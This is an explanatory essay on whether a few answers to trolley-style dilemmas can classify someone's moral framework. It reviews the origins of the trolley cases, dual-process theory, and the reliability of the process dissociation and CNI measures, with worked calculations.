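# Can answers to a handful of dilemmas classify a person's moral framework?

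## Moral frameworks, dilemmas and what a test must show

A moral framework is a general theory of what makes acts right or wrong. The best known are utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Philosophers developed these theories to settle questions about conduct, but psychologists, quiz makers and now AI systems also use their names to describe individual people, often based on a few answers to hypothetical dilemmas. For example, a woman might answer five questions about runaway trolleys, accept one person's death to save several others in four of them, and get the result "You are a utilitarian". Here "utilitarian" is a framework label, meaning the name of a moral framework used to summarize a person's ethics in one or two words.

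Real quizzes are close to this. The *Trolley Problem Ethical Framework Finder* (2024), listed on the product-launch site Product Hunt, is meant to identify a visitor's "Ethical Framework" from answers to 16 trolley questions. In *The Discomforts of Being a Utilitarian*, the bioethicist Zohny describes answering the nine questions of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a research questionnaire, and getting the result "You are very utilitarian! You might be Peter Singer." He has some sympathy with the verdict but hedges it. He says someone who agrees on paper to give a kidney to a stranger probably won't do it. He also thinks a human utilitarian probably should not push anyone in front of a trolley, because nobody outside a thought experiment knows for certain what an act will lead to.

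### The theories behind the labels

Utilitarians are one kind of consequentialist. Consequentialists judge a choice by the state of affairs it brings about (*Deontological Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). Utilitarians identify the good with happiness, satisfied desire or some other form of welfare, which they usually add up or average across everyone. This goes well beyond the common view that it is better to save more lives than fewer. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) stress in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that the full theory is radical, because a consistent utilitarian gives her own child's welfare no more weight than a stranger's and accepts that she must kill an innocent person whenever doing so would produce more good overall.

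Deontologists hold that a choice is right when it conforms to a moral norm, such as a duty or a right, and that good results cannot justify every act. They disagree about how strict these norms are. Immanuel Kant treated some as absolute. He held that lying is always wrong, even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Others defend what Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls threshold constraints, which forbid an act unless enough is at stake. A threshold deontologist might refuse to kill one person to save five but agree to kill one to save a million.

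The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a pluralist version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists his five basic duties: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return favours, to do good, and not to harm. Ross called them prima facie duties, meaning that each counts for or against an act but none alone determines whether the act is right. The duty not to harm normally outweighs the duty to do good, but it gives way when the good is far larger than the harm. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that ordinary morality works the same way. For instance, most people think lying is wrong, but few think it is always wrong.

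Virtue ethicists focus instead on the kind of person one should be. In a trolley dilemma, they would ask what a just or compassionate person would do, and their theory does not settle the answer in advance. A quiz with only two possible results has no category for virtue ethicists.

The label in the opening example now looks less secure. The five questions are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several others. A pro-sacrifice answer, which judges the harmful act acceptable, fits utilitarianism, but it also fits Ross's theory if the benefit is large enough, and threshold deontology if the number saved passes the threshold.

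### Where the trolley cases came from

The philosophers who invented these cases were examining moral principles, not trying to sort people. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, was writing about abortion, which Britain legalised that year (Edmonds, 2025, *Thought experiment 10*). Catholic moralists relied on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm she foresees as a side effect, even if it would be wrong to aim at that harm. Foot examined the doctrine with a pair of cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track where five men are working to a track with one man on it. In the other, a judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, but Foot took it as obvious that the driver should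 steer towards the one man and that most people would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man. She wanted to find the principle that explains the difference.

The doctrine of double effect distinguishes the two cases because the judge aims at a death and the driver does not. Foot rejected this explanation because of another case. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom the staff cannot move. His death would be a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. She proposed instead that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would violate the stricter duty by injuring one person to help others.

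Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a case that this account does not cover, in which a bystander, not the driver, can throw the switch. If he does nothing, he kills nobody and merely lets five people die, so on Foot's principle he ought to leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he may throw it. Yet everyone she asked said that it would be wrong to push a fat man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body, and equally wrong for a surgeon to cut up a healthy visitor and give his organs to five dying patients. She argued that the bystander makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and that turning the trolley does not in itself violate anyone's rights, whereas pushing a man off a bridge does.

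Both articles, as Kahane points out, assume that utilitarianism is false, and the trolley cases began as a problem within deontology. A utilitarian doesn't have this problem, because she gives the same verdict at the switch, on the footbridge and in the operating theatre if the numbers and all the other effects are the same.

Foot and Thomson needed cases on which nearly everybody agrees, because they wanted firm judgments for their principles to explain. For the five-question quiz, a tester instead needs cases that divide people by framework. An answer counts in favour of "utilitarian" over "deontologist" only to the extent that utilitarians give it more often than deontologists do. Almost everyone would throw the switch, so that answer is almost no evidence of a person's framework. The footbridge case divides people better, and the contrast between the two cases attracted psychologists'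 interest.

### How psychologists turned the cases into a measure

Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, asked what causes the different verdicts, rather than what justifies them. They hypothesized that the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch. In each of two experiments, nine people responded to 60 dilemmas while in a brain scanner. Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The researchers divided the moral dilemmas into "personal" cases resembling the footbridge and "impersonal" cases resembling the switch. For each moral dilemma, participants judged the proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

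Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, participants also took longer to call a personal violation appropriate than to call it inappropriate, as expected if they had to overcome an emotional reaction to do so. The samples were tiny, and the researchers called the personal-impersonal distinction a "first cut". They also stated that they had answered a psychological question and had not shown any judgment to be right or wrong. But this was one of the first brain-imaging studies of moral thinking, it appeared in *Science*, and other laboratories adopted the design. Kahane thinks much of the later dominance of sacrificial dilemmas is due to researchers using them because other researchers did.

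This work led to Greene's dual-process theory. The theory originally held that a fast, automatic emotional response to harming someone leads people to reject the sacrifice, while slower, controlled reasoning about outcomes leads them to accept it. In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) reported that difficult personal dilemmas activate brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control, and argued that the two processes sometimes compete.

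The claims about speed have not lasted. Paul Conway, a psychologist who has done much to develop the theory, says in an exchange with Kahane (*Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*) that later research has debunked the version based on reaction times. He defends a "softer" version, in which aversion to harm and deliberation about outcomes run largely in parallel and the stronger one decides the answer. He cites findings that people high in empathic concern tend to reject sacrificial harm, while people who do well on tricky reasoning problems tend to accept it. Kahane replies that the account is incomplete, because it takes little effort to work out that five is more than one, so it remains unclear what the people who think harder are doing.

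Even under the softer theory, people with very different moral concerns can give the same answer. If each process is rated from 0 to 10, one person might have a concern for outcomes of 9 and an aversion to harm of 8, while another has a concern of 2 and an aversion of 1. Both would accept the sacrifice, and a quiz would give them the same label, although the first feels a strong moral conflict and the second hardly cares either way. Researchers later devised two methods, process dissociation and the CNI model, to distinguish such people.

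### What it means to have a framework

"She is a utilitarian" can mean at least three things, and a person can satisfy one of them without the others.

Calling someone a utilitarian can mean that she knows the theory and thinks it is true. Dilemma answers carry some information about this kind of belief. Conway reports data from 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, among whom self-described consequentialists accepted sacrificial harm more often than deontologists or virtue ethicists did. But Conway calls it a non sequitur to conclude that anyone who accepts sacrificial harm holds the theory, because people outside philosophy may accept the harm for quite different reasons. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 people are convinced utilitarians who would all push the man off the footbridge. If 300 of the other 980 would push him too, only 20 of the 320 pushers, about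 6%, would be utilitarians.

Kahane and colleagues advise against relying on people's own reports of whether they accept the theory. They note that people often cannot say which considerations influence their judgments, and that many who like the idea of promoting everyone's happiness drop it once they see what it would require. They also cite evidence that laypeople who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract do not tend to reject the opposing deontological ones.

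The label can instead describe a pattern of judgments. In this sense, she is a utilitarian if her verdicts on many cases match those of utilitarianism, even if she has never heard of its founder, Jeremy Bentham. This is the only sense that a quiz measures directly, and it sets a high standard. According to Kahane, very few participants in dilemma studies accept the sacrifice in every case. Most change their answer from one case to the next, as we would expect of people weighing several duties.

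The label can instead describe how she reasons, meaning that she reaches her verdicts only by comparing total welfare. Two people can agree on every verdict and still reason differently. Conway compares moral verdicts to the choice between a house and an apartment. Some people reliably choose apartments, but nobody supposes that they are applying a principle of "apartmentness". Cost, size and a liking for the place all influence the choice, and their influence varies from buyer to buyer.

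A quiz collects a small sample of judgments and returns a label that most readers will take as a statement about belief or reasoning. Kahane and colleagues see little reason to think that laypeople use explicit ethical theories at all. They propose instead that people have pretheoretical tendencies that make them more or less responsive to what a given theory treats as important, and that their thinking approximates the theory to some degree and "in some but not other respects". Someone may hold that distant strangers matter as much as her neighbours and still refuse ever to sacrifice one person for others. In *The Disunity of Utilitarian Psychology*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues observe that some forms of Christianity and Buddhism teach roughly that combination, and that it appears perfectly coherent.

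Kahane allows, in his exchange with Conway, that philosophers' theories may themselves grow out of psychological reactions that ordinary people share. Kant's principle would then be a worked-out version of the aversion most of us feel in the footbridge dilemma, and it would be reasonable to name such tendencies after the theories. But a tendency would still not be a theory, and the shared origin gives no reason to expect that a person who has one utilitarian tendency will have the rest.

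### What a test must show

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how consistent a score would be with other similar questions or on another day (test-retest reliability). Short quizzes do poorly on both. For example, a person might accept the sacrifice in 60% of all trolley-style cases and take a quiz that draws five cases at random and labels her "utilitarian" if she accepts three or more. If her answers are independent, she gets the label about 68% of the time. Two such quizzes have a 43% chance of labelling her differently, although nothing about her has changed. With 25 questions and the same majority rule, that chance falls to about 26%.

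A score is valid to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure. In one dilemma from the 2001 set, participants judged whether it would be appropriate to murder an annoying architect. Kahane notes that no utilitarian would approve, yet later researchers continued to classify approval as a utilitarian judgment. A person could get the same score every time on a test made of such items, and the score could still measure callousness rather than utilitarianism.

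A framework label also involves a choice between dimensions and types. A dimension is a matter of degree, like height, while a type is a category that a person either belongs to or doesn't, like a blood group. Five yes-or-no answers produce a score from 0 to 5, which is a dimension, and the quiz maker turns it into a type by choosing a cut-off. If the cut-off is 3, people who score 2 and 3 receive opposite labels, while people who score 3 and 5 receive the same label.

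For the woman in the opening example, then, "You are a utilitarian" is a fair summary only if four conditions hold:

1. Her answers measure the right thing. The four acceptances must reflect something distinctive of utilitarians, and not a weak aversion to harm or the common view that numbers count in an emergency.
2. Her answers repeat. Five other trolley questions, or the same five next month, would have to give roughly the same score.
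3. Her answers carry over to other cases. Utilitarianism covers lying, charity, the treatment of animals and what parents owe their children, so the label implies something about her judgments there too.
4. People fall into kinds. There must be a group of people who are utilitarians, with some real gap between them and everyone else, and not just a cut-off on a continuous scale.

The conditions are separate, and failing each has different consequences. If people do not fall into distinct types, a tester can drop the label and report a score. If the answers do not generalize beyond trolley cases, the score still describes how someone judges those cases. But if the answers measure something other than utilitarianism, a score under that name is not worth reporting, even if people score the same when retested.

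## Process dissociation, which separates concern for outcomes from aversion to harm

A count of pro-sacrifice answers cannot distinguish someone who cares strongly about the lives saved from someone who hardly minds the harm. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, tried to separate the two with process dissociation (PD), a method Larry Jacoby had developed to separate automatic from deliberate uses of memory. They added a second kind of dilemma, in which the harm does not produce the better outcome, and compared each person's answers to the two kinds. The comparison gives a U parameter for the weight a person puts on outcomes and a D parameter for their aversion to harm.

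### Matched pairs of dilemmas

One of their pairs concerns a car accident. A young mother carrying a child trips and falls in front of a car. The driver is going too fast to brake and can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady, who would be seriously injured or killed. Participants judge whether it is appropriate to swerve. This dilemma is incongruent because the harm produces the better outcome, so concern for outcomes favours swerving while aversion to harm opposes it. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes the congruent version, in which a group of children is standing where the old lady stood. Swerving would now hurt more people than it saved, so both considerations count against it.

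The pair reveals more than the incongruent dilemma does alone. A person who would hit the old lady but not the children is responding to the outcome. Someone who rejects both swerves seems to be guided by aversion to harm, and neither consideration has stopped someone who accepts both. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, gave this pair to 1,010 people online. About 67% accepted only the swerve into the old lady, 23% rejected both, 9% accepted both and 1% accepted only the swerve into the children.

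Conway and Gawronski's full set has ten such pairs. The topics include abortion, torture, animal research, vaccination and smothering a crying baby whose noise would give away a group in hiding.

### From answers to two scores

The PD model describes each answer as the result of up to two steps. With probability U, concern for outcomes determines the answer, and the person rejects the harm in a congruent dilemma but accepts it in an incongruent one. Otherwise, aversion to harm determines the answer with probability D, and the person rejects the harm in either kind of dilemma. If neither determines the answer, the person accepts the harm.

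In a congruent dilemma, both concern for outcomes and aversion to harm lead to rejection. In an incongruent dilemma, only aversion to harm does. The probabilities of judging the harm unacceptable are therefore:

p(unacceptable, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

p(unacceptable, incongruent) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves U. Dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D:

U = p(unacceptable, congruent) − p(unacceptable, incongruent)

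D = p(unacceptable, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten dilemmas of each kind. Anna rejects the harm in 9 congruent and 5 incongruent cases, so her U is .90 − .50 = .40 and her D is .50/.60 = .83. Ben rejects it in 6 congruent and 5 incongruent cases, so his U is .10 and his D is .56. A simple count of pro-sacrifice answers to the incongruent dilemmas scores them alike, at five each. But Ben also accepted four harms that did no good on balance, while Anna accepted only one. Anna's PD scores therefore show both more concern for outcomes and more aversion to harm than Ben's, which a single scale from "deontologist" to "utilitarian" cannot represent.

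### How precisely 20 answers place one person

Anna's score of .40 is very imprecise. If we treat her answers as independent draws, with a 90% chance of rejecting each congruent harm and a 50% chance of rejecting each incongruent one, the variance of her U is (.9 × .1)/10 + (.5 × .5)/10 = .034. The standard error is the square root of this, about .18, so a 95% range around her score runs from roughly .04 to .76. Ben's standard error is about .22. If both answered 20 new dilemmas of the same kinds, Ben's U would equal or exceed Anna's about one time in five.

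Shorter versions are noisier. Tutic, Haiser and Krumpal (2024), in *Social class and moral judgment*, gave five of the pairs to 2,515 people in Germany. The average U was .42, with a standard deviation of .26. The same calculation gives a person with an average score a standard error of about .28, roughly as large as the standard deviation between respondents. This somewhat overstates the noise, because the calculation includes error from variation in which dilemmas people get, and here everyone answered the same ones. Still, much of the difference between respondents' U scores is probably due to chance.

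Kunnari and colleagues measured the reliability of the scores using nine of the ten pairs. They randomly divided the pairs into a group of four and a group of five, scored everyone on both, and repeated this 10,000 times. After correcting for the shorter tests, they found an average reliability of .30 for U and .33 for D, where 1 is perfect. They regard these as minimum estimates, but both values are far below what psychologists normally accept for measuring individuals. The dilemmas seem to be the problem, because the median correlation between answers to two dilemmas was only .06.

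As Kunnari and colleagues acknowledge, these results do not rule out using PD to compare groups, since chance errors largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of people. Those errors remain in a single quiz taker's score.

A U score also has no fixed meaning, because it depends on the dilemmas as well as the person. The average was .42 in the German sample, about .33 in Kunnari and colleagues' sample and .19 in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* (2025). Anna's .40 could therefore be average or high, depending on which set of dilemmas she answered.

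### What goes with U and what goes with D

If U and D measure concern for outcomes and aversion to harm, they should be related to different things. Conway and Gawronski ran three studies to check this. In the first, people with higher D scores tended to have more empathic concern, to take other people's perspectives more readily and to be more religious. People with higher U scores tended to enjoy effortful thinking, although Kunnari and colleagues describe this link as only a trend. People for whom being moral was more important to their sense of self tended to score higher on both, a relationship that did not show up in the simple count.

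In the second study, 56 students judged the dilemmas, some of them while keeping a string of characters in memory. This cognitive load lowered U and left D unchanged, as expected if weighing outcomes takes mental effort and aversion to harm does not. In the third study, a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised D and left U unchanged.

PD can also change how a familiar finding is interpreted. *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) re-analysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants. On incongruent dilemmas, men accepted the harm more often than women, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52). The difference in U was tiny (d = 0.10), while women scored well above men on D (d = 0.57). On this analysis, men accepted the harm more often mainly because they minded it less, not because they were more utilitarian, as a simple count would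 suggest. Conway, in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, reports a similar pattern for people high in psychopathy, who give more pro-sacrifice answers because their D is lower, not because their U is higher. In 2018, Conway and colleagues used PD again to defend sacrificial dilemmas against the charge that they measure only callousness.

*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that U involves reasoning. Its eight studies had 4,204 participants and between them used questionnaires on thinking style, tests of reasoning and measures of brain anatomy. Several also used PD. Better and more willing reasoners were more inclined towards utilitarian solutions but no less averse to harm. The German data show a similar pattern. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles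 whose intuitive answers are wrong, correlated .17 with U and −.02 with D. The correlation with U is weak, but a reliability of .30 would cut any true correlation nearly in half.

Other results from 2013 replicated less well. In the German sample, D had almost no correlation with empathic concern (−.03) or moral identity (.00), and U correlated negatively with moral identity (−.13), whereas Conway and Gawronski had found a positive correlation. Noise in a ten-dilemma test could explain the missing correlations, but it does not easily explain the change of sign in a sample of this size.

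The cognitive load result is also in doubt. In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants in which researchers tried to encourage or hinder careful thinking. On average, these manipulations had no significant effect on judgments about sacrificial dilemmas. They also had no significant effect in the 12 studies, with 2,577 participants, that allowed a PD analysis.

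Conway and Gawronski also pointed to the correlations among the scores. U and D were only weakly correlated or uncorrelated, but each correlated strongly with the simple count, which they took as a sign that the count mixes two separate processes. Kunnari and colleagues tested this argument by simulating 10,000 people who answered at random. The correlation between U and D was zero, and the share of incongruent harms rejected correlated −.71 with U and .68 with D. The formulas alone can therefore produce the pattern, so the case for two processes has to rest on outside measures, such as reasoning tests, that correlate with one score and not the other.

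### When the two considerations conflict

In the process dissociation model, aversion to harm (D) affects the answer only when concern for outcomes (U) has not already decided it. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that U in effect bypasses D, so whenever both are active in an incongruent dilemma, concern for outcomes determines the answer.

The assumption is easy to relax. Let w be the chance that aversion to harm wins such a conflict. The equation for congruent dilemmas stays the same, since there is no conflict in them, and the other becomes:

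p(unacceptable, incongruent) = (1 − U)D + wUD

Standard PD sets w at 0. We cannot tell from a person's answers whether 0 is right, because they give only two proportions and there are now three unknowns. The table gives Anna's and Ben's scores under three rules, all of which fit their answers perfectly.

| Which consideration wins a conflict | Anna's U | Anna's D | Ben's U | Ben's D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
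| Outcomes always (standard PD) | .40 | .83 | .10 | .56 |
| Each half the time | .63 | .73 | .14 | .54 |
| Aversion to harm always | .80 | .50 | .20 | .50 |

The objection weakens only the conclusion that Anna is more averse to harm than Ben, because that difference disappears in the last row. Her U is higher than his in every row.

Dual-process theory gives little support to the standard rule, because in Conway's softer version concern for outcomes determines the answer only when it is stronger than the aversion to harm. The rule could be defended by reading U as the probability that concern for outcomes determines the answer, but Anna's U would then depend partly on how much she minds harm, and the method would not have fully separated the two.

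The choice of rule affects real findings too. Ludwig and colleagues gave 61 students dilemmas in which the harm was either a means to the rescue or a side effect of it. They expected only D to differ, since this distinction doesn't change who lives and dies. D was indeed higher when the harm was a means (.80 against .62), but U was also much lower (.28 against .55). Recalculating their group averages under the opposite rule, in which aversion to harm always overrides concern for outcomes, gives a result close to their prediction, with D still higher (.61 against .29) but U nearly the same (.72 against .77). In their two later experiments, the same recalculation leaves U almost unchanged in the "personal" dilemmas, where the agent inflicts the harm directly, but not in the "impersonal" ones, so the opposite rule doesn't completely solve the problem either.

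Claims that something affects U alone are especially sensitive to the choice of rule. Suppose that D is .60 and a distraction lowers U from .40 to .20. People will then reject 48% of incongruent harms instead of 36%. Under the opposite rule, D equals that percentage, so a researcher would conclude that the distraction had also made people more averse to harm. The 2013 load experiment reported an effect on U alone, as do newer studies. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments*, found that prompting people to think about money raised U but had no significant effect on D. *More Utilitarian or Less Deontological?* (2026) reports the same pattern for matching tasks, compared with tasks in which people choose between options or rate them. The gender result depends less on the rule, because women also reject more incongruent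 harms than men and would therefore score higher on D under either rule.

The formula for D also fails when a person rejects every congruent harm and accepts every incongruent one, because U is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Tutic and colleagues had to leave 94 people out of their main analysis for this reason. These respondents' answers matched the utilitarian pattern perfectly, but PD cannot measure whether they minded the harm.

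### Mistakes and disagreements about the dilemmas

Quinlan and Cohen object more generally that the model does not allow for mistakes. If someone tries to choose the better outcome but misreads the dilemma, the model treats the error as a lack of concern for outcomes. If Anna gave the wrong answer one time in ten, her expected U would fall from .40 to .32 and her expected D from .83 to about .74, even though her values had not changed. Kunnari and colleagues suggest that such mistakes could explain part of the link between U and scores on reasoning tests, since reflective people may read the congruent dilemmas more carefully.

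People may also read a dilemma correctly and disagree with its designers about what is at stake. In the congruent abortion case, a young woman with no income asks a surgeon for an abortion because having a baby now would make life very hard for her and the child. The designers expected both concern for outcomes and aversion to harm to count against the abortion. Yet 74% of Kunnari and colleagues' participants accepted abortion both here and in the incongruent version, where the woman will die without one. A strict utilitarian who thinks an early abortion deprives nobody of welfare that counts has no reason to refuse. Accepting the abortion in the congruent case still lowers her U by .10 in a ten-pair test and by .20 in the five-pair German version.

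The torture pair has a similar problem. About 28% of participants accepted torture to prevent a bombing that would damage only property. Kunnari and colleagues doubt that so many people lack both concern for outcomes and aversion to harm, and suspect that some imagined a more dangerous bomb than the designers intended. Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin raised the same objection to the CNI model, which uses similar dilemmas.

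D can be misleading even for a participant who reads carefully and agrees with the designers about every case. Causing harm in these dilemmas always requires her to act, so she can reject it by doing nothing. If she is reluctant to intervene in anything, she will reject the harm in both versions and get a high D, whether or not harming people troubles her.

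## The CNI model, which adds a preference for doing nothing

Process dissociation (PD) cannot separate a moral objection to harm from a general reluctance to act. In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017), Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues proposed the CNI model to separate the two. They added dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action, so doing nothing breaks the norm. The model estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I).

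### Four versions of one dilemma

The original battery has six scenarios, each in four versions. In one, a surgeon has five patients who need organ transplants after a car accident, and another who has been in a coma for weeks and will probably not wake up. The table follows the scenario text that *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2021) reprints.

| Proposed act | Without the organs, the five will | The norm favours | The outcome favours |
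|---|---|---|---|
| End the coma patient's life support and take his organs | die | not acting | acting |
| End the coma patient's life support and take his organs | have lifelong health problems | not acting | not acting |
| Stop a colleague who plans to do this | have lifelong health problems | acting | acting |
| Stop a colleague who plans to do this | die | acting | not acting |

Participants judge whether the proposed act is acceptable. The first version is a standard sacrificial dilemma. PD uses only the first two versions. In the last two, the surgeon can prevent the killing by informing the hospital director, so doing nothing no longer protects the coma patient.

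### The tree and its equations

The model describes each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, consequences determine the answer, and the person accepts the act only if its benefits outweigh its harms. Otherwise, the norm determines the answer with probability N. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. An I above .5 therefore means a preference for inaction, and an I below .5 means a preference for action.

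The probabilities of accepting the act in the four kinds of dilemma are:

p₁ (norm forbids the act, benefits exceed costs) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p₂ (norm forbids the act, costs exceed benefits) = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p₃ (norm requires the act, benefits exceed costs) = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p₄ (norm requires the act, costs exceed benefits) = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

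Suppose Clara has a C of .3, an N of .4 and an I of .5. The last term in each equation is .7 × .6 × .5 = .21, and (1 − C)N is .7 × .4 = .28. She therefore accepts 51% of the acts that a norm forbids when their benefits outweigh their costs, and 21% when they don't. For acts that a norm requires, the figures are 79% and 49%.

We can also work backwards from these figures to C, N and I. C is the difference that consequences make, .51 − .21 = .30 (.79 − .49 gives the same result). The norm makes a difference of .79 − .51 = .28, and dividing that by (1 − C) gives N = .40. Dividing p₂ by (1 − C)(1 − N) gives 1 − I = .21/.42 = .50, so I is also .50. Real answers rarely fit the equations exactly, so researchers use the values of C, N and I that make the observed answers most probable.

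Another hypothetical person, Dan, has the same C of .3 as Clara but an N of 0 and an I of .7, so he ignores norms and prefers to do nothing. Like Clara, he accepts 51% and 21% of the forbidden acts, so PD would give them identical scores, a U of .30 and a D of .70. They differ only when a norm requires action, where Clara accepts 79% and 49% of the acts and Dan still accepts 51% and 21%. A trolley quiz made up of standard dilemmas contains only cases where a norm forbids the act, so it could not distinguish them however many questions it had.

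### The 2017 studies

Gawronski and colleagues ran two studies on each of four topics, with 1,543 participants in all. The table shows the estimates as they appear in a later defence of the model, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*.

| Groups compared | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women, first study | .19 / .22 | .15 / .33 | .48 / .56 |
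| Men / women, second study | .16 / .23 | .26 / .40 | .46 / .53 |
| Low / high cognitive load, first study | .21 / .18 | .25 / .25 | .47 / .52 |
| Low / high cognitive load, second study | .21 / .17 | .28 / .27 | .46 / .55 |
| "Is it acceptable?" / "Would you do it?", first study | .20 / .25 | .39 / .33 | .48 / .61 |
| "Is it acceptable?" / "Would you do it?", second study | .23 / .22 | .32 / .23 | .44 / .58 |
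| Low / high psychopathy, first study | .25 / .20 | .25 / .12 | .57 / .53 |
| Low / high psychopathy, second study | .27 / .13 | .36 / .00 | .59 / .53 |

Women were more sensitive to norms than men and more inclined to do nothing. PD had shown a large gender difference in aversion to harm, and on this analysis part of that difference comes from women's stronger general preference for doing nothing.

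Cognitive load had no significant effect on C or N in either study, but it made people more inclined to do nothing. This conflicts with the 2013 PD experiment, in which load reduced the weight people gave to outcomes. The new result is not secure either. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in an earlier article also called *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, found that it seemed to come largely from a single dilemma.

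People asked whether they would perform the act had a much higher I than people asked whether it was acceptable. They also had a somewhat lower N, although that difference was significant only in the second study. Two quizzes with the same dilemmas could therefore give the same person different scores if they worded the question differently.

The psychopathy results bear most directly on framework labels. Earlier studies had found that people high in psychopathy give more pro-sacrifice answers, and some researchers described them as more utilitarian. In the second study here, the high group had an N of zero and about half the C of the low group. With these estimates, the model's equations predict that the high group would accept about 54% of harms that do more good than damage, against 46% in the low group, and 41% of harms that do more damage than good, against 19%. The high group accepts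 more harm of both kinds and responds less to the difference between them, so a simple count of pro-sacrifice answers is misleading. In an online discussion titled *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas*, Gawronski says it therefore "makes no sense" to conclude that psychopaths are disposed to make utilitarian judgments.

### Scores for one person

All of these results compare groups. In the same discussion, Gawronski says the model's one major limitation is that it gives no individual scores, because 24 dilemmas are too few to fit it to one person. Each of the four proportions is based on only six dilemmas. If we treat Clara's answers as independent draws, the standard error is about .19 for her C of .30 and .27 for her N of .40, so we could not be confident that she responds to consequences at all.

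Körner, Deutsch and Gawronski doubled the battery to 48 dilemmas in 2020, which would reduce Clara's standard errors to about .13 and .19. In four studies with 723 participants, Gawronski and colleagues compared scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered dilemmas and estimated a reliability of .65 for C, .67 for N and .35 for I. The values for C and N are about twice those that Kunnari and colleagues found for PD, but much of the difference could come from the longer test, because the standard formula for how test length affects reliability predicts about .53 and .57 for PD with 48 dilemmas.

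A reliability of .65 is useful for research on how C relates to other traits, but it leaves a wide margin of error for one person's score. The 95% range extends about 1.2 standard deviations either side of the score, so someone who scores average might belong anywhere from roughly the 12th to the 88th percentile. The I score is much less precise.

Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, avoid fitting a model at all. They calculate each person's scores by simple arithmetic:

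C = (p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − p₄)/2

N = (p₃ − p₁ + p₄ − p₂)/2

A = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/4

A, which replaces I, is the overall rate of accepting the acts. Clara would get a C of .30, an N of .28 and an A of .50. Her C is unchanged, and her N is lower only because Liu and Liao do not divide it by (1 − C). These formulas work for anyone who has answered at least one dilemma of each kind, and researchers can correlate the results with other measures. But the answers are just as noisy, so Clara's C from 24 dilemmas would still have a standard error of .19.

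Two experiments that Baron and Goodwin reported in 2020 give an idea of how reliable such scores are. In the first, they scored 100 people in effectively the same way on 20 dilemmas, some new and some from the original battery. Reliability was .56 for consequences, .30 for norms and .28 for action or inaction. In the second, with another 100 people and 16 dilemmas, the reliabilities were .59, .32 and .42.

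### Whether participants accept the stated norms and consequences

The CNI model depends on participants seeing each dilemma as its designers do. Baron and Goodwin doubt that participants do. Their main evidence comes from the two versions in which the norm and the outcome favour the same answer. They call an answer "perverse" if it goes against both. In the first 2017 study, 29% of answers were perverse when the norm and the outcome were both against the act, and 32% when both were for it.

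In the model's equations, these rates are p₂ and 1 − p₃, and they add up to (1 − C)(1 − N), the probability that neither consequences nor norms determine the answer. The model therefore implies that consequences and norms together determined only about 39% of the answers, and that a preference for action or inaction determined the other 61%.

Baron and Goodwin think many of these participants disagreed with the designers. In the second version of the transplant case, for example, the designers assume that killing the coma patient would do more harm than good. But he will probably never wake up, and his organs would spare five people serious lifelong health problems. A utilitarian could reasonably accept the killing, yet in the model, her answer would count as evidence against her sensitivity to consequences. Stopping a colleague can also have its own consequences, such as retaliation or weakened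 lines of authority.

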